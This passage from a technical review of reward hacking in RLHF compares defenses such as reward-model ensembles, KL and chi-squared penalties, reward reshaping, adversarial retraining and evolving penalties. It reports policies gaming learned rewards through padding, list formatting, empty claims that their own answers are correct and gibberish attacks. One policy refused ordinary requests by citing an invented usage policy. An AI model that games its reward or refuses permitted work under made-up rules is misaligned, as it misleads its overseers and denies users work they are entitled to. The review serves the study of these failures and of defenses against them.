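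Nobody had trained these members to ignore length or formatting, so the results show only that an ensemble doesn't create an invariance its members lack. Whether it would preserve an invariance they had learned depends on where the leftover sensitivity comes from. Averaging should reduce sensitivity that comes from the random seed, but every member may share sensitivity that comes from the training method. For example, the off-topic pairs in Liu and colleagues' RRM still allow a length bonus that applies only to on-topic answers, and five models trained this way could all learn it.

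### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* quantifies the cost of similar errors. If each of $J$ members has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

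Here $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent members that would do equally well. For five members with a correlation of 0.6, it is $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.6) = 5/3.4$, or about 1.5. Adding more such members can never raise it above $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

The paper then bounds what best-of-K search can exploit. Let $v$ be the variance of the mean score's error, and suppose that this error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. The selected response's score then exceeds its true reward by at most

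$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from any constant error that applies to every response to the prompt. The expected loss of true reward, compared with the best of the $K$ candidates, is at most twice this amount. With $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 32$, the bound on the overstatement is 2.63 for one reward model, 2.17 for the five correlated members and 1.18 for five independent ones. Correlation therefore reduces the improvement from 55% to 18%.

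The assumption about tails rules out the rare, large bonuses that caused the worst failures in the theory section. When the assumption holds, the bound is loose. In simulations with normal errors, the average loss of true reward never exceeded 12% of the bound.

An audit of real reward models found that four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be too low, because the audit used another learned judge as its reference for quality, and any error in the reference looks like an error that all four judges share. If the judges' errors were independent and the reference's error had the same variance as theirs, the correlation between their measured errors would be 0.5.

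A second test used an answer key to check how well five judges chose among 32 answers, written by a very small model, to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Choosing by their mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other method tested for combining the five scores was reliably better than the mean.

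### Larger and more varied ensembles

In theory, a large enough ensemble can recover an invariance that none of its members has. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers $n$ reward models drawn independently from all those that a training procedure might produce. As $n$ grows, the true reward of a policy optimized against the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy optimized against $\bar r$, the average reward over all possible models. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

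If $\bar r$ equals the true reward, the ensemble approaches the best result possible at that KL penalty. If the training procedure has a consistent bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that the biased reward favors. Individual members may therefore reward or punish padding, as long as those errors cancel across training runs. If most runs reward padding, adding members only makes the ensemble's bias more consistent.

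The rate also leaves out a constant that can be very large. The worst-case bound contains the factor $e^{2B/\beta}/\beta$, where $B$ is the largest absolute score and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally, so the theorem does not show how many members are enough in practice.

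Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried evaluators that differed from one another far more than Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, which were trained from different random seeds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to write empty justifications, such as a statement that the only logical conclusion was that its answer was correct.

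They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

Averaging log-probabilities already lowers the reward heavily when one evaluator disagrees with the rest. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 for four evaluators at 50%. The policy therefore probably had to find text that almost all of the evaluators would rate highly, and it did so even though they came from different developers.

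### What disagreement can reveal

With equal error variances, and no differences between members that are constant across a prompt's responses, the expected variance of the members' scores for one response is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

For five members with a correlation of 0.6, the disagreement is $0.32\sigma^2$ and the error of their mean has variance $0.68\sigma^2$. The two always add up to $\sigma^2$. Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging removes, and a policy can exploit the rest.

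*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also proves that no calculation on the scores can recover the rest. Suppose all five members give answers with lists two extra points. The lists may really make these answers two points better, or they may add nothing and every member overrates the answers by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can tell them apart. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, a small amount of such evidence largely prevented the late collapse when a single evaluator was given the correct answer for 1% of the training problems.

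Rising disagreement between members is still a useful warning that a policy is exploiting errors specific to some of them. In the PPO experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the variance between members nearly tripled when the policy optimized their mean with clean labels. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalized variance. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that reward models agreed less on how to rank responses as reinforcement learning went on, especially when their pretraining differed. Steady disagreement is much less informative, because a policy can exploit a flaw shared by all members without changing how much they disagree.

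*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that, across individual responses, disagreement correlates with gold score at −0.70 on attack responses and −0.05 on ordinary ones. This suggests that a disagreement penalty may mostly add noise while the policy is still writing ordinary text. The stronger correlation is partly due to the attack itself, which rewarded responses that the second reward model scored badly.

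When someone can name the nuisance feature, the padding test supplies the missing outside evidence. If the ensemble's score consistently rises after padding, that rise is an error even when every member agrees. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how long the policies' summaries became, but a similar test on those summaries would show how much of the reward came from length itself.

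## Limits on how far the policy may move

Another approach limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Unlike an ensemble, it leaves the score that the policy optimizes unchanged. If padding doesn't affect a reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses, it probably won't affect the scores for responses from a policy that has hardly changed.

The limit also restricts improvement. If quality is normally distributed, the square-root law from the theory section implies that a KL divergence of 0.5 allows average quality to rise by at most one standard deviation. The same bound applies to length, confidence or any other normally distributed feature, because KL divergence measures how much the policy's output distribution changes, whether or not the outputs improve.

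A small divergence can therefore hold a large change in one nuisance feature. A policy that goes from lists in 8% of its answers to lists in 50%, about the rate that Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant reached, needs a KL divergence of only

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.08} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.92} \approx 0.61,$$

slightly less than best-of-4 uses.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several different KL penalties, using a proxy reward model of the same size. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training earlier would have. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result could be sensitive to the training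 settings.

Liu and colleagues, whose policy learned to refuse requests by citing an invented usage policy, found something similar with a judge that doesn't reason. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy without a KL penalty and with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. According to the gold judge, all the policies ended up hacking the reward to a similar degree.

Some experiments are more favorable to the penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergence. A penalty can improve a run that would otherwise go on for too long without making any given amount of policy movement safer.

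The penalty therefore delays when the policy exploits failures in a trained invariance without fixing them, because it doesn't change how the reward model scores a padded answer. If the invariance fails on answers that end with a numbered list, it does so at every value of $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ only makes the policy write fewer such answers.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage without repairing the reward. It also cites two large training recipes from 2025 that dropped the penalty. Both were for reasoning, and at least one used rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence about learned reward models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested learned reward models and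 replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. This usually produced better policies than a tuned KL penalty at sizes from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### When a small divergence buys unlimited reward

The protection a KL penalty gives depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, meaning that $e^{sx}P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$.

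If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are provably policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If quality itself is light-tailed, the average quality of these policies approaches the starting policy's as the KL divergence shrinks, no matter how high their average reward is.

The proof uses a policy for which a fraction $1/t$ of responses have errors above a chosen threshold $t$. Those responses add at least one point to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and for a light-tailed error, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

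| Error threshold, $t$ | Share of responses above it after optimization | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the light tail, gaining a point of reward requires nearly one unit of divergence, however extreme the errors are. With the heavy tail, the divergence needed per point falls towards zero. In the last row, only one response in 1,000 is different, so average quality hardly changes. Changing a fraction $100/t$ of responses, with a much larger $t$, would add 100 points and still require almost no divergence.

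The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, its average then rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed. The closed-form solution gives some intuition for this. Its factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so when error and quality are independent, selecting for error doesn't interfere with selecting for quality.

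Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient are not. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other responses have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But a response can score 10 in two ways. It can have a quality of 10, which happens less than once in $10^{23}$ responses, or it can be mediocre with an error of about 9, which happens a few times in a million. Nearly all the responses that pass a high threshold are therefore mediocre, and their average quality never exceeds 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but selection still favors the top of the mediocre range, so it should be 1.)

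A reward model with a trained invariance could easily have tiny errors on the polished answers that resemble its training data and large errors on odd, mediocre text where the invariance fails.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that wrote the best of these strings in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

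This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models. But a sample of 16,000 texts is too small to rule out failures that occur once in a billion, and light-tailed scores don't show that errors are independent of quality. The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores suggests that errors do depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues also favor this explanation for the fall.

### A penalty that grows as fast as the possible error

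In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee using only the correlation between the proxy and true reward on the starting policy's responses. They call a reward function an $r$-correlated proxy if this correlation is $r > 0$, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than under the starting policy.

Their guarantee replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm:

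$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

Let $u$ and $v$ be the gains in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

$$v \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(u - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.5, true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain comes with a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so true reward may fall.

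A single rare response shows why a limit on chi-squared divergence works and a limit on KL divergence doesn't. If the response has probability $q$ and error $e$, it adds about $qe^2$ to the variance of the error, so a good correlation still allows $e$ to be as large as roughly $1/\sqrt{q}$ standard deviations. Raising the response's probability to $p$ can then add as much as about $p/\sqrt{q}$ standard deviations to the average error. The chi-squared divergence is about $p^2/q$, so its square root is also about $p/\sqrt{q}$. For $q$ of one in a million and $p$ of 1%, $p/\sqrt{q}$ is 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.08. If $q$ shrinks and $p/\sqrt{q}$ stays at 10, the KL divergence goes to zero, so no limit on KL divergence can give the same guarantee.

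Capping the chi-squared divergence also limits drift in every nuisance feature, including unmeasured ones. The average of any feature can move by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, whatever the shape of its distribution. A cap of 0.25 would let the share of answers with lists rise from 8% to about 22% at most, but it would also stop average quality from rising by more than half a standard deviation.

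Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a gold model as the true reward. They tuned each penalty's coefficient using the true reward and took the median of five runs:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice between the two. Their results differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across runs with the KL penalty.

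The choice of penalty mattered more in simulations where a policy acts over many steps, because small changes to each action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy trained with a KL penalty on individual dosing decisions did no better than the starting policy. A chi-squared penalty on the overall distribution of states and actions raised true reward from −72,600 to −47,600. For single responses, measuring movement by individual actions is equivalent to measuring it by the overall distribution, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

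The guarantee requires the value of $r$ on the starting policy's own responses. Neither a fixed benchmark of other models' responses nor a low correlation between score and length provides that value.

### Optimizing against the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same assumption further. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the starting policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. That worst case has an exact formula:

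$$v_{\text{worst}} = r\,u - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - u^2}$$

The difference $\chi^2 - u^2$ is the part of the policy's movement that its proxy gain doesn't account for, so only that part reduces the guaranteed gain. In the example above, with $r = 0.8$, $u = 1$ and a divergence of 1.5, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared this with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on a language-model task, using a proxy with 70 million parameters and a true reward model with 8 billion. Rewards are measured relative to the starting policy. The worst-case reward improved from −1.84 to −0.10, but the true reward fell from 8.30 to 5.38. Protection against reward functions that were not the real one therefore removed about a third of the improvement over the starting policy, which is a large loss. The size of the loss depends on $r$, and there is no principled way to choose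 $r$. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept 0.4, which gave the best worst-case reward on this task.

One way to be less pessimistic is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a simulation of pandemic policy, this version had a worst-case reward of 0.65 when the true reward used only the features in the proxy. When the true reward could also include political cost, which training had left out, the worst case fell to −0.17, a familiar problem with incomplete feature lists. The linear version was not tested on text, where the features might be length, confidence and flattery.

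### Discounting responses whose training signal could flip

The methods described so far limit the policy's movement as a whole. SignCert-PO, introduced by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead treats each response separately. It builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

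If the score is a linear function of the final activations $h$ with weights $w$, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. The smallest change to $w$ that would flip its sign has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. If $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the multiplier is negative and training moves the response's probability in the opposite direction. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that the multiplier is negative for a chosen fraction of each batch.

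Some invented responses show what this does to a leftover bias, with $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Response | Advantage | Distance from the group's average activations | $\Delta$ | Advantage after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Padded, scores just above average | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 | −0.35 |
| Padded, scores just below average | −0.05 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
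| Nonsense with a large undeserved bonus | 3.00 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.60 |

The method works against small biases. If a reward model is nearly invariant to padding, padding changes the activations a lot but the score very little, so $\Delta$ is small. A slight remaining preference for padding puts padded responses above the average more often than below it, so training pushes them down more often than up. Individual pushes can still be strong in either direction, even though the score is almost neutral. The method has little effect on a large, confident error, the kind a policy finds when an invariance fails badly on unfamiliar text.

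Ono and colleagues tested it with gold models on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. These are win rates against reference responses, with the best of three other defenses for comparison:

| Task and policy | Starting policy, % | Dr.GRPO, % | Best other defense, % | SignCert-PO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
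| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helped most when the proxy was weakest. With Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's final gold score was also higher than the best score Dr.GRPO reached at any point in training, so stopping Dr.GRPO at the ideal moment would not have matched it. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty did not improve on early stopping in this way.

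The method still needed a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, which isn't possible in ordinary training. They did not track length or any other nuisance feature, so the results don't show whether the method preserved an invariance or just slowed the policy's search for other errors.

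### Targets and ceilings for the reward

Developers can also limit how much reward the policy may collect. Many add up the scores of several reward models that each cover one aspect of quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) treats each model as useful only up to some threshold and uses constrained reinforcement learning to keep the policy from going past it. The method adjusts each model's weight during training. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the thresholds depend on how the models' scores correlate, so testing each model separately isn't enough to find them.

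Finding the thresholds is the hard part. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model. It first trains policies without a KL penalty and plots their proxy scores against gold model scores to find the threshold. It then trains a new policy to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the initial policy. The exact solution is the same reweighted policy that a KL penalty gives for some value of $\beta$, so with one reward model the constraint is a way to decide when to stop optimizing. The policy will pad its responses if padding reaches the target score with the least movement from the initial policy.

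Fu and colleagues reshape the reward instead. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response's score with the score of a response from the starting policy:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reshaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new response would win. A lead of 3 points gives 0.953 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so doubling the lead adds only 0.045. Bounding the reward rules out the heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but it doesn't repair a failed invariance. The reshaped reward rises whenever the original does, so a padded answer that scored higher than a concise one still does.

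After one pass through the training prompts with PPO and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy trained on the raw score won 0.1% of length-controlled comparisons with the starting policy, while the PAR policy won 70.8%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mostly makes good performance last longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. PAR's effect was smaller with GRPO, which fits their view that PAR helps largely by stabilizing the learned baseline that PPO uses and GRPO lacks.

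Their comparison included *ODIN*, using only the quality score that is supposed to ignore length. The *ODIN* policy won none of its comparisons, and its responses were the longest of all nine methods. They averaged about four times the length of the starting policy's responses, against 2.2 times for the policy trained on the raw score. A broken length invariance would explain the extra length, but so would other causes, such as a reward for repetition. Trimming those responses and scoring them again would help settle the question.

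## Updating the reward while the policy searches

Limiting how far the policy moves does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers can also let the policy move, look at what it writes, and correct the reward for that kind of text. If a policy has begun to pad its answers to history questions, annotators can compare padded and concise answers to those questions, and the next reward model can train on these comparisons where the last one had to extrapolate. The next policy may then find no error worth exploiting, or it may find another subject on which padding still raises the reward, or a different error.

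### Retraining on the latest policy's responses

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole procedure. In each round, developers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, collect preferences between them, train a new reward model and optimize a policy against it. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance $d$, and the constants stay the same from round to round, the final gold score is

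$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 40$, a single round ends well past its peak with a gold score of 3.1, while four rounds would reach 17.0. Going from one round to two adds 6.9 points, but going from three to four adds only 2.9. All of the gain comes from offsetting the $\beta$ term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to failures on unfamiliar responses, the kind that break a trained invariance. Iteration does not reduce errors that behave like random noise on familiar responses. The formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

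Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models smaller than the policy. They collected preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four in every design they tested.

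The best design pooled the preference data from every round and restarted the policy each time. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Pooling helps partly because it gives the reward model more data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts were also much better than the first round's, so fresh responses matter too.

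Discarding old data could also let a corrected bias return. Suppose the first policy pads its answers and the second reward model learns not to reward padding. The second policy then writes concise answers that flatter the user. If the third reward model trains only on those answers, its data contain no examples of padding, so it may reward padding again.

These experiments used a learned gold model and tracked no nuisance features, so they can't show whether a preference for length or flattery shrank.

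### Adding attack responses as rejected examples

Iterated RLHF relies on ordinary training to expose reward model errors. The defense in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* searches for them beforehand with Adv-RM, the attacker that learns to write responses on which two reward models disagree. It pairs each successful attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt that scores above average, and labels the attack as rejected without an annotator checking the label. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. The attacker then trains against the new model. The researchers stopped after two rounds, when the attacker no longer succeeded.

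With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the synthetic setting, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better than without the repair, so the repair mostly delayed the decline. The policies' responses in that setting also grew little in length, although the method does not target length.

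Compute tripled from 224 to 672 GPU hours because each round trains another attacker and another reward model. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the attacks resemble one another. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, too small a change to predict that training would stay stable for much longer.

The researchers measured robustness with the same attack that had supplied the training examples. They retrained the attacker in each round, which is a harder test than replaying old responses, and the first repair of the Go program KataGo failed that kind of test. But every round used the same method, which can't find a flaw that both of its reward models share. Nobody tested the repaired models against a different attack, such as the scrambled vocabulary that produced multilingual gibberish. The longer policy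 training is better evidence, because an ordinary policy gets no reward for disagreement between reward models.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y).$$

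Here $n_t$ is the number of penalties active at step $t$ that apply to the response, according to a language model that checks it against the whole list. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Every five steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits that training is reinforcing, and proposes a penalty. Dynalize adds at most one penalty at a time, and only if the habit appears in responses to at least two prompts. It drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any longer.

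Suppose a plain reply scores 1.0 and a reply that opens with filler and ends with two stacked questions scores 1.8. If both habits are on the list, the second reply's score drops to 0.8, below the plain reply's.

The main test was clinical counseling, where a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote the next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In MindEval, an external benchmark, the policy held conversations with 50 simulated patients, and a language model rated the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. A second test used short stories, which a language model scored out of 100 on a creative writing benchmark. Training lasted 200 steps.

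| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score, steps 150–200 | Reward model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the habits spread to most responses. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Letting the policy continue its own conversations for several turns, so that the reward model's input included the repetition, didn't prevent the decline either.

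About half of the 0.45-point gain on MindEval comes from one criterion, which rates whether replies are natural and free of formulaic phrases. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66. Many of the penalties target such phrasing, so the improvement is partly expected. The average rise of 0.29 on the other four criteria is harder to dismiss as a direct effect of those penalties.

Dynalize doesn't make the reward invariant to anything. If a habit earns an undeserved bonus of 0.7, a penalty of 0.5 leaves a bonus of 0.2, so the policy still gains from the habit. If the bonus is 0.1, the same penalty makes the habit lower the reward by 0.4, and the policy has a reason to avoid it even where it would be appropriate. When Dynalize drops a penalty, the reward model's original bonus returns in full. This may be why the penalty for excessive length in stories, added at step 25, had to be restored at step 45.

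Outsiders can't repeat the counseling experiment because its reward model is proprietary and its conversations are private, though the story experiment uses a public reward model and public prompts. Language models wrote the penalties, applied them and graded the results. Two further judges agreed that Dynalize ended ahead, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, but they rated the same simulated conversations, and no psychologist rated any of them. The method also can't act until a habit is common enough for the proposer to notice.

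### Retraining on the exploits that a policy found

The penalties and the responses that triggered them are also useful for repairing the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs from the counseling run. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and had an original reward score above the 75th percentile, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

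The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. When a new policy trained against it, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, much as before. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20.

The two lists overlap more than that suggests. At least five penalties on the new list closely match old ones, including those for stacking questions, restating the patient's words before asking anything, and explaining the clinical rationale at length. So the retraining apparently failed to remove some of the biases it targeted, even on text much like its own training pairs. Other penalties are new, including one for replies cut down to a fragment such as "Night." or "Talk soon."

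That last habit looks like overcorrection. Most of the original penalties were for replies that said too much, so the preferred responses in the new pairs were probably shorter, and the reward model may have learned that shorter is better. The researchers also required preferred responses to score high under the old reward model. This could have reinforced exploits that nobody had noticed yet, because responses containing them would be more likely to score high and be labeled as good.

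A direct test would add "Okay" or a second question to the new policy's replies and score them with both reward models. Without this test, we can't say how much of the second decline came from bias substitution and how much from biases that survived the repair.

### Why the two repairs ended differently

| | Adv-RM | Baldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the bad examples | An attacker rewarded for disagreement between reward models | An ordinary policy's responses, flagged by a language model |
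| Added pairs | About 1,000 | About 15,000 |
| Rounds of repair | Two | One |
| Task | General instructions | Counseling |
| Policy size | 8 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
| Accuracy on a fixed test, % | 83.3 → 84.0 | 78.5 → 78.6 |
| Later policy training | Stays above the starting model two to three times as long | Benchmark score still rises and then falls within 200 steps |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The Adv-RM researchers measured how long it took for the decline to begin, while Baldo and colleagues recorded that it occurred. A reward model that doubled the number of useful steps but still led to a decline could count as a success by the first measure and a failure by the second.

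Adv-RM's 1,000 pairs did more than the counseling repair's 15,000, even though the counseling pairs show what a policy really does under ordinary training and so ought to be more useful. One guess is that Adv-RM's examples generalize better. Its attacks are mostly obvious garbage, such as text without punctuation, and a reward model might learn from them to score strange text lower in general, which would block many exploits at once. The counseling exploits are ordinary phrases, harmless in any single reply, so learning to penalize one may do little to lower the score of the next.

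The second round probably also helped, because it caught errors that the first repair had left or created. The effects of task and training length are harder to separate. Counseling replies resemble one another, so a single rewarded phrase can spread through nearly all of them, and a larger policy may reach that point in fewer steps. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

### A detector trained alongside the attacker

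One comparison does hold the policy and task fixed. Beigi and colleagues compared Adv-RM's repair, a reward model retrained on responses from their own attacker (the "Hacker"), and Adversarial Reward Auditing. Adversarial Reward Auditing keeps the original reward model and discounts suspicious scores using the "Auditor", a detector that the Hacker learned to evade.

The Auditor's examples of genuine responses are preferred responses from the preference data, checked against a measure of the true goal. Not every high-scoring Hacker response is an exploit, so the method picks out suspicious ones with

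$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. $C$ is the cosine similarity between two changes in the reward model's internal activations: from the rejected response to the Hacker's, and from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then $G = 2$. If $C = 0.9$, the Hacker's response resembles an ordinary improvement and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C = 0.2$, $S$ is 1.6 and the Auditor learns to flag the response.

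During policy training, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

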